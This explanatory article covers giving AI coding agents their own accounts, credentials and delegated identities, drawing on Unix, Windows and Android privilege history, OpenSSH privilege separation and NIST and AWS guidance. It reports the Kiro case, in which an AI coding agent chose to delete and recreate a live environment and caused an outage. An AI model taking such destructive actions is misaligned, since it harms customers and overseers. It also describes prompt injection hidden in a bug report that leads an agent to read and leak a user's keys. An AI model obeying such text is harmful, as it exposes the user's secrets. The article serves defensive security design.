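# Giving AI agents their own accounts, credentials and identities in operating systems

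## How a computer decides who is acting

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a web service. Agents on a personal computer usually run under the account of the person who started them. They open that person's files and use their passwords, and the logs record the agent's actions under that person's name. Engineers and standards bodies are working on an alternative in which the agent has its own operating-system account, credentials and audit trail. The effect of this change would depend on how computers already tell one actor from another, which is based on a scheme about fifty years old.

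### Principals and permissions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out most of the vocabulary for this subject. A principal is the entity to which a system grants permissions, which makes it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". To authenticate a requester is to check that they are who they claim to be, for instance by asking for a password. To authorize a principal is to grant it access to something, and to revoke that access is to take it away. An access control list (ACL) belongs to a file or other object and lists the principals that may use it, usually with what each may do.

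Saltzer and Schroeder picture every protected object behind a wall with a door and a guard. One kind of guard admits people who can prove they are on a list of names, and another admits anyone with the right ticket. Most real systems use both kinds. The two differ in accountability, because a guard who checks only the ticket doesn't know how the bearer got it. Laptops today protect files with lists, while many web services accept tickets in the form of access tokens and API keys.

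A principal need not correspond to one person. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user who is responsible for very valuable information but sometimes uses the computer for unrelated work. For that work, the user can log in as a different principal that has no access to the information, so an accident cannot affect it. This applies their principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Doing so limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

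On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, each account has a number called a user identifier, or UID. The kernel (the core of the operating system) labels every process, or running program, with a UID. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a process has several of these labels. The real user ID determines who owns the process, and the effective user ID normally determines what it may do. When one process creates another, the child receives copies of its parent's IDs. If the child then loads a new program, its real ID stays the same, and its effective ID can change only if the program's file has a special setting, as the file for the administrator's tool sudo does.

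Windows achieves the same result with a different identifier, the security identifier (SID). According to Microsoft, when a user logs on with a valid password, the system creates a record of the user's SID, groups and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. Microsoft calls this record an access token, but "process token" is less confusing because the record is unrelated to the tokens that programs send to web services.

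On either system, the basic check compares the label on the process with the permissions on the object. The result does not depend on which program is running or whose instructions it is following.

### Alice starts a coding agent

Alice, a programmer, opens a terminal on her laptop, moves to her project's folder and starts a coding agent. She asks it to fix a reported bug and open a change request, which is how programmers submit an edit for their colleagues to review. The AI model usually runs on a remote server. The laptop runs the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands and returns the results.

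Say Alice's UID is 1000. Her terminal runs as 1000, and so does the harness she starts from it. The harness launches Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, and later a test runner, which launches whatever scripts the project contains. All of them run as 1000.

| Step | Account on the laptop | What the step relies on | Name on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report on the code-hosting site | Alice | Her access token | Alice |
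| Edit a source file | Alice | Her write permission | Alice, as the file's owner |
| Run the tests | Alice | Her environment variables and network connection | Alice |
| Commit the change | Alice | The name and address in her Git settings | Alice, as author |
| Upload the change | Alice | Her SSH key | Alice |
| Open the change request | Alice | Her access token | Alice |

Some harnesses add a line naming the agent to the commit message. The line is useful to readers, but it is only text that anyone could type.

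The job requires one project folder and one repository, but the agent can reach much more. Alice's SSH key, which she uses to log in to servers and upload code, is in a file that only its owner may read. The agent runs under her UID, so the kernel lets it read the file. A passphrase on the key helps less if Alice has already unlocked it for the session, because the helper program that holds the unlocked key will normally let any of her processes use it. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a developer's account of the same situation, adds cloud credentials, the shell's settings file and the .env files where projects keep their passwords to the list of what the agent can reach.

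Environment variables are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts, and developers often keep access tokens in them. If Alice set one in her terminal before starting the agent, the harness inherits it, and by default so do the test runner and every script it starts. *Claude --dangerously-skip-permissions*, a guide to running one coding agent without approval prompts, lists browser profiles among the things the agent can reach. A profile contains the cookies that keep Alice logged in to websites. Some browsers encrypt these cookies with a key that the operating system protects, so a copy of the profile folder does not always provide a working login.

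GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* states that the built-in file tools of the company's own agents stay inside the project's repository and skip files that Git is set to ignore. But the agents' shell commands can reach the network, all files including ignored ones, and all but three environment variables.

Most harnesses can ask the user before doing something risky. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the file tools need approval to work outside the starting folder. It adds that this boundary is a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* likewise notes that the agent could have read the secrets file without asking.

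A sandbox, in which the operating system itself runs a command with reduced permissions, sets a firmer limit. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both offer one. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that Codex starts with a real user's permissions. Its default mode then lets it read almost anywhere but write only in the project folder, and blocks internet access unless the user turns it on. This kind of sandbox limits what a command can reach, but the command may still run under the user's name.

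### The trouble with a borrowed identity

Alice's agent has a borrowed identity: it acts as the user, and systems cannot tell the two apart. Four problems follow.

The agent gets too much access, because it has all the access Alice has accumulated over the years, whether or not it relates to the bug. Alpert (2025) observes that separate user accounts do form a security boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one. Users therefore have no good way to let an agent use the rest of the computer while withholding the password manager, the bank and the cloud keys. Operating systems do require separate permission for a few actions, such as recording the screen, but Alpert points out that a user who wants an AI to operate the computer has to grant most of these permissions anyway.

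When an agent runs in Alice's account, nobody can confidently attribute an action to one or the other. If a file vanishes, a log that records accounts will show only that UID 1000, the account they share, deleted it. The kernel tracks which process started which, so an investigator who catches the process while it is running may be able to trace it to the agent's harness. A remote service that received Alice's token has no such record. Alice cannot show that the agent deleted a file, and she could also blame the agent for a file she deleted herself. For this reason, *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns against running agents in local user accounts.

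An administrator also can't revoke the agent's access alone, because revocation works on principals and credentials, and the agent has none of its own. Disabling the account locks Alice out, and cancelling her SSH key breaks everything else that depends on it. Alice can close the terminal, which usually ends the session, but any program the agent has left running in the background has the same UID as her text editor, so the UID can't be used to tell them apart.

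For the same reason, a rule about accounts cannot apply to the agent without also applying to Alice. Her employer might want to keep agents out of a payroll folder that she opens every day, but the folder's ACL can only allow or block her account, which the agent shares. OpenAI's engineers had this problem with the Windows firewall. Wiesen reports that a rule for the user also applied to the real user, and a rule for Python applied to every use of Python, so they had to run the agent's commands as a separate principal. The problem is less severe on Linux and macOS, which can restrict a process and its descendants without changing the account they run under. That does not help the code-hosting site, which still cannot distinguish the agent from Alice.

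Agents still borrow the user's identity by default, mostly because this takes no work. Nobody has to create an account or decide what it may access. The agent can use Alice's compiler, Git settings and logins from the first command, and a coding agent without them would be of little use to her. NIST acknowledges that the arrangement is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

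The agent's reach matters more because the agent may act on instructions that didn't come from Alice. It reads text from other people all day, and some of that text may be hostile. Prompt injection is text in a document, page or tool result that an agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A stranger wrote the bug report that Alice's agent reads, and could have included a comment that is invisible on the web page but present in the text the agent receives. In that comment, the stranger could request a "diagnostic" that involves reading the shell's settings file and putting the contents in the reply.

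The stranger can steal a key without breaking into anything. *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that the text only has to influence a process that can already run commands. Reading local files and making network requests are ordinary parts of programming, and together they are enough for the theft. The key could leave in a web address, a commit message or an upload to a public repository, any of which might look normal to a user who has approved forty prompts that day. The instructions may also come from a project's documentation, a software package or an outside tool. Anthropic lists safeguards against such attacks but says that no system is completely immune.

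Security engineers knew about the underlying weakness long before there were language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

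Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has more rights than its caller and that the caller leads to use them for the caller's ends. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are like tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file,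 but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

Alice's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the bug report has no rights on her laptop, the agent has all of hers, and her SSH key corresponds to the billing file. If anything, the agent is easier to mislead than the compiler, which took a file name from its caller and did one fixed thing with it. The agent acts on sentences, which can describe any action on any file.

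### Delegated and own identity

Two other arrangements make the agent a first-class principal, meaning it has its own identity rather than being part of somebody else's. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to be able to distinguish agents from people, and ask how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" a user.

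With a delegated identity, the agent has its own identity but acts for a named user, and the system that decides can identify both. If the coding agent submitted a change request for Alice, the code-hosting site could take both their permissions into account. With only its own identity, the agent acts under its own name and permissions, with no user's authority behind the individual request. The request would then identify the coding agent alone, and the site would allow it only if somebody had given the agent itself the right to open change requests.

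An agent can act under more than one identity during a single job, because each system determines separately who is acting. If Alice runs the agent under a separate account on her laptop but gives it a copy of her access token for a code-hosting site, the laptop identifies the agent by its own account, while the site identifies it as Alice.

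## What background services and phone apps taught about separate accounts

Most accounts on a typical Unix-like system already belong to background services, such as web and mail servers, and at most one belongs to a person. *dynamic users with systemd*, a 2017 post by a developer of the software that starts and stops services on many Linux systems, calls such an account the service's "security identity". Engineers settled on this arrangement after trying several others, and attackers targeted most of them.

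### From root to one account per service

Early Unix services commonly ran as root, the administrator's account (UID 0), which can override almost any permission check. Some had good reason to, because only root could listen on the low-numbered network ports that mail and login services use, or start a program as another user. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) points out that the Unix kernel distinguishes mainly between root and everyone else, so a service that needed one of root's powers got all of them.

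The mail server Sendmail became the standard example of the danger. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) repeats his 1995 complaint that any minor bug in Sendmail's 41,000 lines of code was a major security risk. He counted fourteen announced security holes in 1996 and 1997 and then stopped counting. In 2003, a researcher found another hole, in the code that extracts an address from a message header. It let an attacker take over the whole machine by sending it an email.

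One early remedy was to run services that didn't need root under a shared account with few rights. Unix had an account called "daemon" for this purpose (a daemon is a background service), and some administrators used another called "nobody", though it was never meant for running services. *The nobody user* (Juan Tapiador, 3OHA, 2022) traces "nobody" to NFS, a system for using files stored on another computer. NFS identified users by number (UID), and root's UID is 0 on every machine, so root on one machine would have had root's access to files on the other. To prevent this, the server could treat any request from UID 0 as coming from UID 65534, an untrusted account named "nobody".

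Sharing an account among services failed because the kernel uses the UID to isolate processes from each other. Two services with the same UID can stop each other, inspect each other's memory with debugging tools and overwrite each other's files. Debian's *Lack of policy on which files should be owned by which user*, a bug report from 2000, says that the "daemon" account on one Linux system owned files of the printing software, the queue of scheduled jobs and the data of an unrelated computing project. An attacker who took over any service running as "daemon" could have tampered with all of it. Fedora's *Rename "nobody" user* later called sharing "nobody" among services "a severely misguided concept".

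Saltzer and Schroeder had warned of this kind of problem in 1975. Under their principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimize the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, because each one is a possible path for information between them. A shared account applies least privilege to the services as a group, but it doesn't protect them from one another.

Background services came to have separate accounts, one per service. Under a Linux Foundation standard, services should generally run under individual user IDs (UIDs), and "daemon" remains only as a legacy name. De Boyne Pollard (2017), in *Don't abuse nobody for running dæmons*, dates that note to 2002 and considers it years late. *The PostgreSQL User Account*, a page of the database's manual published by Postgres Pro, recommends that the database's account own the data but not the program files, so that an attacker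 who takes over the running server cannot alter the program.

A service that needs root only briefly can start as root, open its network port and then switch permanently to its own account. As 3OHA explains, the process must give up its privileged groups before its root user ID, because changing groups requires root. If it switches its user ID first, it keeps group rights that its programmer believed it had lost.

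### Mail delivery under the recipient's account

Bernstein divided qmail, his replacement for Sendmail, into several programs with different privileges, and only a couple of them ran as root. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Privsep and privdrop*, the mail server Postfix took the same approach around the same time.

qmail changes accounts to avoid permission checks that Sendmail had to make itself. Both mail servers let users write a file of delivery instructions, which may tell the server to run a program on each message. Sendmail read this file with its own elevated rights, so it needed code to check whether the user was allowed to read the file and to remember which user's account the program should run under. Bernstein recalls inspecting thousands of files that his own instructions had created and finding that Sendmail had occasionally run his program under another user's UID. In qmail,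 a small delivery program starts under the recipient's UID before it reads the instructions, so the kernel makes the permission checks and any program the instructions name inherits the right UID.

This also defends against the confused deputy problem. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the qmail delivery program has only the recipient's rights while it follows the recipient's instructions, so the recipient can't use it to gain extra rights.

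### How OpenSSH divides a login server

A server for remote logins is harder to divide than a mail server, because it needs root for as long as the user stays connected. If OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol, gave up root after opening its port, it could not prove the server's identity with a private key, open a terminal for the user or start processes under the user's account.

Provos and colleagues solved this with privilege separation, which splits a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input runs under an account with few rights. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is a different idea, that access should depend on two independent conditions, like a safe-deposit box with two keys.) For each connection, OpenSSH starts a privileged process called the monitor, which creates an unprivileged child. The child restricts its view of the file system to an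 empty directory and switches to a UID and group with no rights before reading any data from the remote client. It has one channel to the monitor, over which it can make only a few kinds of request.

| Stage | What the child requests | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on encryption | Suitable numbers for the key exchange | The numbers, from a file the child can't open |
| Proving the server's identity | A signature on the exchange | The signature, but never the private key |
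| Naming the user | Whether this user may log in | Yes or no |
| Checking the password | Whether the password is correct | Yes or no |
| After login | A terminal for the user | A terminal that is already open |

The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only requests that belong to the current stage. At the start, the child may request only the numbers and the signature. It can request a user lookup only after the key exchange, and a password check only after naming a user. If the child makes a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends. An attacker who takes over the child therefore can't get a terminal just by requesting one, because the monitor must first verify the password itself.

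After a successful login, the connection should have the user's rights, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root to become another user. The child therefore sends its state, including the encryption keys, message counters and half-processed data, to the monitor and exits. The monitor creates a new child, which switches to the user's UID and restores the state, so the connection continues without interruption. The new child can do whatever the user can do, but still needs the monitor for anything that requires root.

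Provos and colleagues made a fairly small change to OpenSSH, altering about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. Including the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses, they counted 17,589 lines (68%) that run without special privilege and 8,391 (32%) that run with it. From this they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure because it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code.

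Privilege separation hardly changed speed. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.767 seconds without it and 0.774 with it, and a 10-megabyte file transfer took 1.989 seconds without it and 1.994 with it. These differences, and those in the tests with compression, were smaller than the variation between runs.

The better evidence is five real bugs, each of which let an attacker become root. Attackers could exploit three of them without logging in. These were in a function that processed network packets, the zlib compression library and the code for challenge-response authentication. With privilege separation, an attacker who exploited one of these would control only an unprivileged process confined to an empty directory. The other two bugs, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, required a login first, and the attacker would have had only the rights of the account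 they had logged in to. Provos and colleagues inferred these outcomes from where each bug was in the code and did not stage the attacks. But some of the bugs were unknown when they built the system, so they could not have designed it around those bugs. The zlib bug was in somebody else's code, so a review of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

A hijacked child can still make network connections from inside the server's network, or use up the machine's memory and processor time. It can also send malformed requests that might trigger a bug in the monitor, so the list of requests has to be short enough to check thoroughly. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory, and its instructions include a warning to administrators not to let any other service use the child's account.

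### Separate identities for Windows services

Windows went through much the same sequence. Many of its services ran as Local System, the most powerful account. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a bug in the service that handles remote procedure calls, which are requests from one program to another over a network. The service ran as Local System, so the worm gained full control of each computer it infected.

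Moses, in *Services Hardening in Windows Vista*, describes three choices developers had when a service needed a protected file. They could run the service as Local System, loosen the file's permissions so that a weaker account could use it, or create an account just for that service. The third was the safest, but somebody had to manage the new account's password. Windows also had two built-in accounts with fewer rights, Local Service and Network Service, but many services shared them, which repeated the "nobody" problem. Microsoft's *Per-service SID* notes that giving one service access meant giving it to every other service in the same account.

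Windows Vista let a service have its own SID without a separate account, but only if the developer requested one. Windows calculates the SID from the service's name, so there is nothing to register and no password to manage. It adds this SID to the process token along with the account's SID, so an ACL can name the individual service. Moses gives the example of an antivirus program that runs in a shared, low-privilege account. An ACL on the program's files can admit only the antivirus service, so malware that takes over another service in the same account cannot change them. The firewall can also apply rules to a single service, such as blocking all network access for one that never needs it.

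Adding this kind of protection to older systems took a lot of work. In 2008 the researcher Cesar Cerrudo published code that let an attacker inside a Windows service gain greater privileges, and Microsoft decided to bring much of Vista's service protection to earlier versions. Microsoft's *Service isolation explanation* (2008) predicted that the update would change about as much code as Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which had been a major overhaul. The attack required a service with the privilege to impersonate other users. A separate identity gives a process limited protection if the process can also take on other identities.

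### One account per phone app

Services have their own accounts because no particular person is using them. On desktop systems, applications that a person starts traditionally run under that person's UID, as Alice's coding agent does. Android, which runs on the Linux kernel, instead gives each app a unique UID and a directory that the app owns, as *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains. The kernel therefore treats a game and a banking app on the same phone as different users, even though the same person installed both.

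The rest of the system can also use the UID to identify an app reliably. When an app requests the phone's location, the location service checks whether the app's UID has permission. If two people share a tablet, the same app has a different UID for each of them. Android reserves 10,000 numbers for apps and adds 100,000 for each further user, so the UID identifies both the app and the person.

The separate UIDs were not enough. Processes running as root were barely restricted, and an app could make its own files readable by every other app, by mistake or for convenience. Memory cards often used a file system that doesn't record who owns a file. Google added more protections over the following decade. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android 5 introduced system-wide rules that apps can't override, Android 8 limited the requests apps can make to the kernel,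 and Android 9 stopped apps built for it from making their files readable by every other app. Apps now share files through controlled channels. To open one of the user's PDFs, for example, an app has to call up the system's file chooser, and it gets access to the document the user picks.

Early versions of Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Google moved the more sensitive requests to the moment of use in Android 6 because, as Mayrhofer and colleagues put it, users "were not sufficiently equipped to make such a decision at installation time". Later versions let users allow access to their location, camera or microphone only while they are using the app, or only once.

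### Accounts that last as long as the job

Accounts on ordinary Linux systems remained scarce. Most distributions reserved about 1,000 UIDs for services, and removing a service normally left behind the account its installer had created, because a file records its owner as a number. If an administrator deletes the account with UID 950 and the system later gives 950 to a new service, that service also gets every file the old one left behind. *Dynamic Users with systemd* suggests that this might be a design flaw in Unix. Distributions avoided the problem by never reusing the numbers, so creating an account for something that runs for ten seconds wasted a UID.

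The service manager systemd can now create an account when a service starts and release it when the service stops. It picks a free UID from a range of about 4,300. To prevent leftover files, it makes most of the file system read-only to the service and keeps the service's temporary files in a private area that it deletes at the end. If the service needs to keep data between runs, systemd puts the data inside a directory that only root can enter and makes the data visible only to that service. Another service that later gets the same UID can't reach the data because it can't enter that directory. When the original service returns with a different UID, systemd changes the ownership of its files to match.

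This makes it practical to create an account for a single task. In an example from the same post, a command that sorts lines of text runs under a fresh UID in the middle of a chain of other commands. The UID disappears when the chain finishes.

### Bernstein's objection

Bernstein, who split qmail among several accounts, later decided that the split hadn't helped. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and ten years later nobody had collected. He attributes this to qmail having little code and few bugs, and says minimizing privilege contributed nothing. He calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" because it may reduce the damage from a hole but almost never fixes the hole.

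Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote qmail, gave its program for sending outgoing mail a separate account. He boasted in the original documentation that an intruder who controlled this account still couldn't take over the system. He later pointed out that the intruder could still read and alter all the outgoing mail, which is what a mail server's users care about. He makes the same point about a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Researchers had blocked it from reading the disk, but a bug in it still let attackers redirect the user's web connections, so the bug still needed fixing.

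Bernstein uses separate accounts in his own design, which aims to arrange programs so that an attacker who takes complete control of one gains nothing of value. A program that converts a compressed picture runs under a dedicated UID with no access to files or the network. It can only read the picture and write out the result. Somebody who hijacks it with a malicious picture can make it produce any image they like, but they could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. This works because all the input comes from one source. A mail reader that handles messages from many senders in one process lacks this protection, since a malicious message can take over the process and alter the other messages.

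Saltzer and Schroeder give the main reply. They recommend least privilege and their other principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and such principles tend to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws. Bernstein wrote qmail, a small program, with extraordinary care that few others have matched. He admits that a bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole, and that confining a program surely takes less work than removing all its bugs. OpenSSH had bugs that its developers didn't know about, and limiting the damage meant that an attacker who exploited them would cause minor trouble instead of gaining root access.

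OpenSSH's design also comes close to meeting Bernstein's own standard. Before login, each child process serves a single connection and has no rights. Someone who hijacks it gains little beyond control over their own failed login and the ability to make network connections from the server. Separate accounts seem to help most when each one handles input from one source and can reach only what that source could already affect. They help much less with a program like qmail's sender, which has a separate account but handles everybody's mail.

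### What carries over to agents

The case against shared accounts also applies to agents. If Alice's employer ran every agent under one account called "agent", a hijacked agent could interfere with all the others, just as a hijacked service running as "nobody" could. systemd's temporary accounts suit agents well too, because many agent jobs are short and the accounts leave little to clean up. SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to programs, extends the practice of one identity per service across many networked machines.

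OpenSSH's narrow requests are probably the most useful precedent. The exposed child can obtain a signature but never sees the private key. An agent could likewise ask a small trusted program that has Alice's SSH key to upload to her repository, so a prompt injection could not make the agent reveal the key. OpenAI has divided Codex on Windows into several programs with different rights in a broadly similar way. Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker would gain complete control of the child, which is a sensible assumption about an agent too. Attackers needed a programming error to hijack OpenSSH, and its developers could fix that error, but a prompt injection may not depend on any particular line of code.

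For the same reason, Bernstein's objection applies more strongly here. Alice's agent combines her instructions with a stranger's bug report and the project's documentation in one process, as did the mail readers he warned about. A separate account could keep the agent away from her browser profile, but it wouldn't stop the bug report from influencing the agent's code, because the agent's job is to write that code. Alice can't use his preferred solution, removing the flaw, because nobody has a complete defense against prompt injection. She therefore has to rely more on limiting the damage than qmail did.

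The biggest difference between services and agents is that engineers know in advance what a service needs. A mail server listens on certain ports, keeps a queue and delivers messages, so its developer can write the permissions once for every installation. OpenSSH's entire list of privileged requests before login fits in a short table. Alice's agent, however, fixes a bug today and might update a database or reorganize her photographs tomorrow. She can either limit it to what the current task needs and change its permissions for each new task, or give it enough access for any task, which is nearly what it had under her own account.

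Services also mostly work on their own files. PostgreSQL's account owns the database, and an Android app owns its directory. Alice's agent, however, has to edit files that belong to her and that she needs to keep editing afterwards. Android's file chooser handles this well for one document at a time, but a coding agent may read hundreds of files in an afternoon and run a compiler and tests that Alice has set up under her account. qmail's solution was to run the program as the user it serves, but that would give the agent Alice's UID, so it would still be borrowing her identity. A separate account for the agent therefore needs a way to share the project folder without sharing the rest of her home directory.

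## Choosing whose identity the agent uses

Someone has to decide whose authority an agent will act with before creating an account for it. The agent can use the user's identity, act for the user under a delegated identity, or act only under its own. The choice affects how much a hijacked agent can reach and whose name appears in the logs. If more than one person can give the agent instructions, it also affects what people other than the user can obtain through it.

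### The case against borrowing

Standards bodies and large vendors mostly agree that an agent shouldn't act as if it were its user. In NIST's 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo compare the practice to sharing a password. They want organizations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates the agent.

Two of NIST's objections to local user accounts concern Alice's employer more than Alice. The employer can't easily keep a central register of agents that run on people's laptops under their owners' names, and such agents tend to rely on long-lived credentials stored in local files. NIST admits that the problem is harder with consumers. An online shop has little control over which agent a customer uses, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing their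 credentials until the secure method is also easy.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends delegation, with a credential that identifies both the user and the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent research has converged on the same idea. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorization software, would let agents act only with a user's delegation. That would exclude agents that work purely under their own identity, which is the basis of one Anthropic product.

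AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, distinguishes between separating identities and separating permissions. If a company gave an agent its own name but copied all of Alice's permissions to it, the logs would be accurate, but the agent could do as much damage as before. AWS therefore recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with only the permissions its tasks need. (A role, in AWS, is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily.) It also recommends a company-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. An agent acting for a user passes along the user's details but never holds the user's credentials.

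OpenAI (2026) promises that each "AI coworker" on Frontier, its platform for businesses to build and manage agents, has its own identity and explicit permissions. It compares this to how companies take on staff, giving them access to the right systems and setting limits. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement what happens when an employee asks one of these agents for something the employee isn't allowed to see.

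### The Kiro outage

One widely reported case of an agent with its operator's permissions occurred at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

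According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it. The newspaper also described a second outage, which involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon disputes the cause and the scale. It blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also quotes a narrower denial from the company, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

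The two accounts disagree more about blame than about permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the newspaper's description of a tool that inherited its operator's permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same faulty role could have deleted the same environment. But if Kiro had had its own, narrower permissions, it couldn't have used the engineer's excess ones.

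A separate identity with an equally broad role would not have prevented the outage, which is why AWS recommends separating permissions as well as names. Its guidance now lists agents reusing human roles as a mistake to avoid and rates the risk as high. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Docker, which has an interest in selling protection for agents, argues that human operators had always relied on a colleague to ask "are you sure?", and that Kiro had no colleague to do so. Peer review restores that check whichever identity the agent uses.

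### What the job requires

Alice could reasonably use all three arrangements in the same week. The right one depends on whether she is present, whether other people also direct the agent, whether the work continues after her session ends, and whether the result has to appear under her name.

| Job | Alice present? | Several people steer? | Outlasts her session? | Must appear under her name? | Identity that fits |
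|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to her email | Yes | No | No | Yes | Delegated, or borrowed if the mail service offers nothing else |
| Fix a bug and open a change request | Yes | No | Sometimes | Usually | Delegated |
| Update outdated libraries every night | No | No | Yes | No | Own |
| Answer questions in a team's chat channel | Sometimes | Yes | Often | No | Own, ideally with a check on who is asking |

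Borrowing Alice's identity is easiest to defend while she is at the keyboard, since she can watch the agent and approve its riskier actions. But her presence may protect her less than it seems to, because people who want the work to continue get used to clicking "allow". NIST compares agents that ask too often to attackers who send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop.

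A nightly job runs when nobody is there to approve its actions. If it runs with Alice's authority, its permissions also change when she changes teams, and it may stop working if she leaves and her employer disables her account. A job that belongs to the team rather than to Alice should have its own identity and a named person responsible for it.

When several people steer the agent, it's unclear whose identity it should use. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a chat channel, the agent's access might depend on who typed the last message. It might also depend on who connected their account first, in which case everyone else would be using that person's access.

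Some results have to come from Alice. A customer who receives an email expects to know who sent it, and a reviewer may want to ask Alice about her change request. A delegated identity can also put her name on the result, which weakens this argument for borrowing her identity. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub lets an outside program (a "GitHub App") post a comment on behalf of a user. The page shows the user's picture with the app's badge on top. If the action produces an audit log entry, it lists the user as the actor and notes that the request came through an app.

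Borrowing a person's identity remains the fallback for services that support only human accounts, such as an old website that accepts only a username and password. Delegation requires a service that can record both the person's identity and the agent's, and giving the agent its own identity requires somebody to create and maintain it.

### Alice, Bob and ten repositories

The arrangements also differ in how much they expose. Suppose Alice may open repositories 1 to 10, her colleague Bob may open 1 to 4, and their employer has granted the agent access to 3 to 6. Either Alice or Bob can ask the agent to read code.

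| Arrangement | The agent can reach, when Alice asks | The agent can reach, when Bob asks |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows Alice's identity for everyone | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Borrows the identity of whoever asks | 1 to 10 | 1 to 4 |
| Uses only its own identity | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Needs both the user's and the agent's permission | 3 to 6 | 3 and 4 |

If the agent borrows Alice's identity, a successful prompt injection exposes ten repositories, compared with four if the agent uses only its own identity. In the second case, though, Bob can ask the agent to read repositories 5 and 6, which he can't open himself.

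*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines Bob's case precisely. Let R be the set of permitted (actor, resource) pairs. A confused deputy attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent accesses the target for the user. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it needs the database for administrative work.

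Requiring both permissions closes this gap. The agent can then access only the resources that both it and the user are allowed to access, so neither gains access through the other. The agent is allowed to access repositories 3 to 6. When it works for Alice, who is allowed to access 1 to 10, it can reach all four. When it works for Bob, who is allowed to access 1 to 4, it can reach only 3 and 4.

GitHub already works this way when an app acts for a user. In GitHub's example, the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, so the app's token for that user gives access only to B. The rule also covers the type of access, so an app with write permission can only read when it acts for a user who may only read. The same app can instead authenticate as itself, in which case only the app's permissions count. A developer can therefore move from the last row of the table to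 the one above it by using a different token.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the intersection of permissions to whole chains of delegation. If Alice's agent gives part of her task to a second agent that is allowed to open repositories 5 to 8, the second agent can open only 5 and 6 for her.

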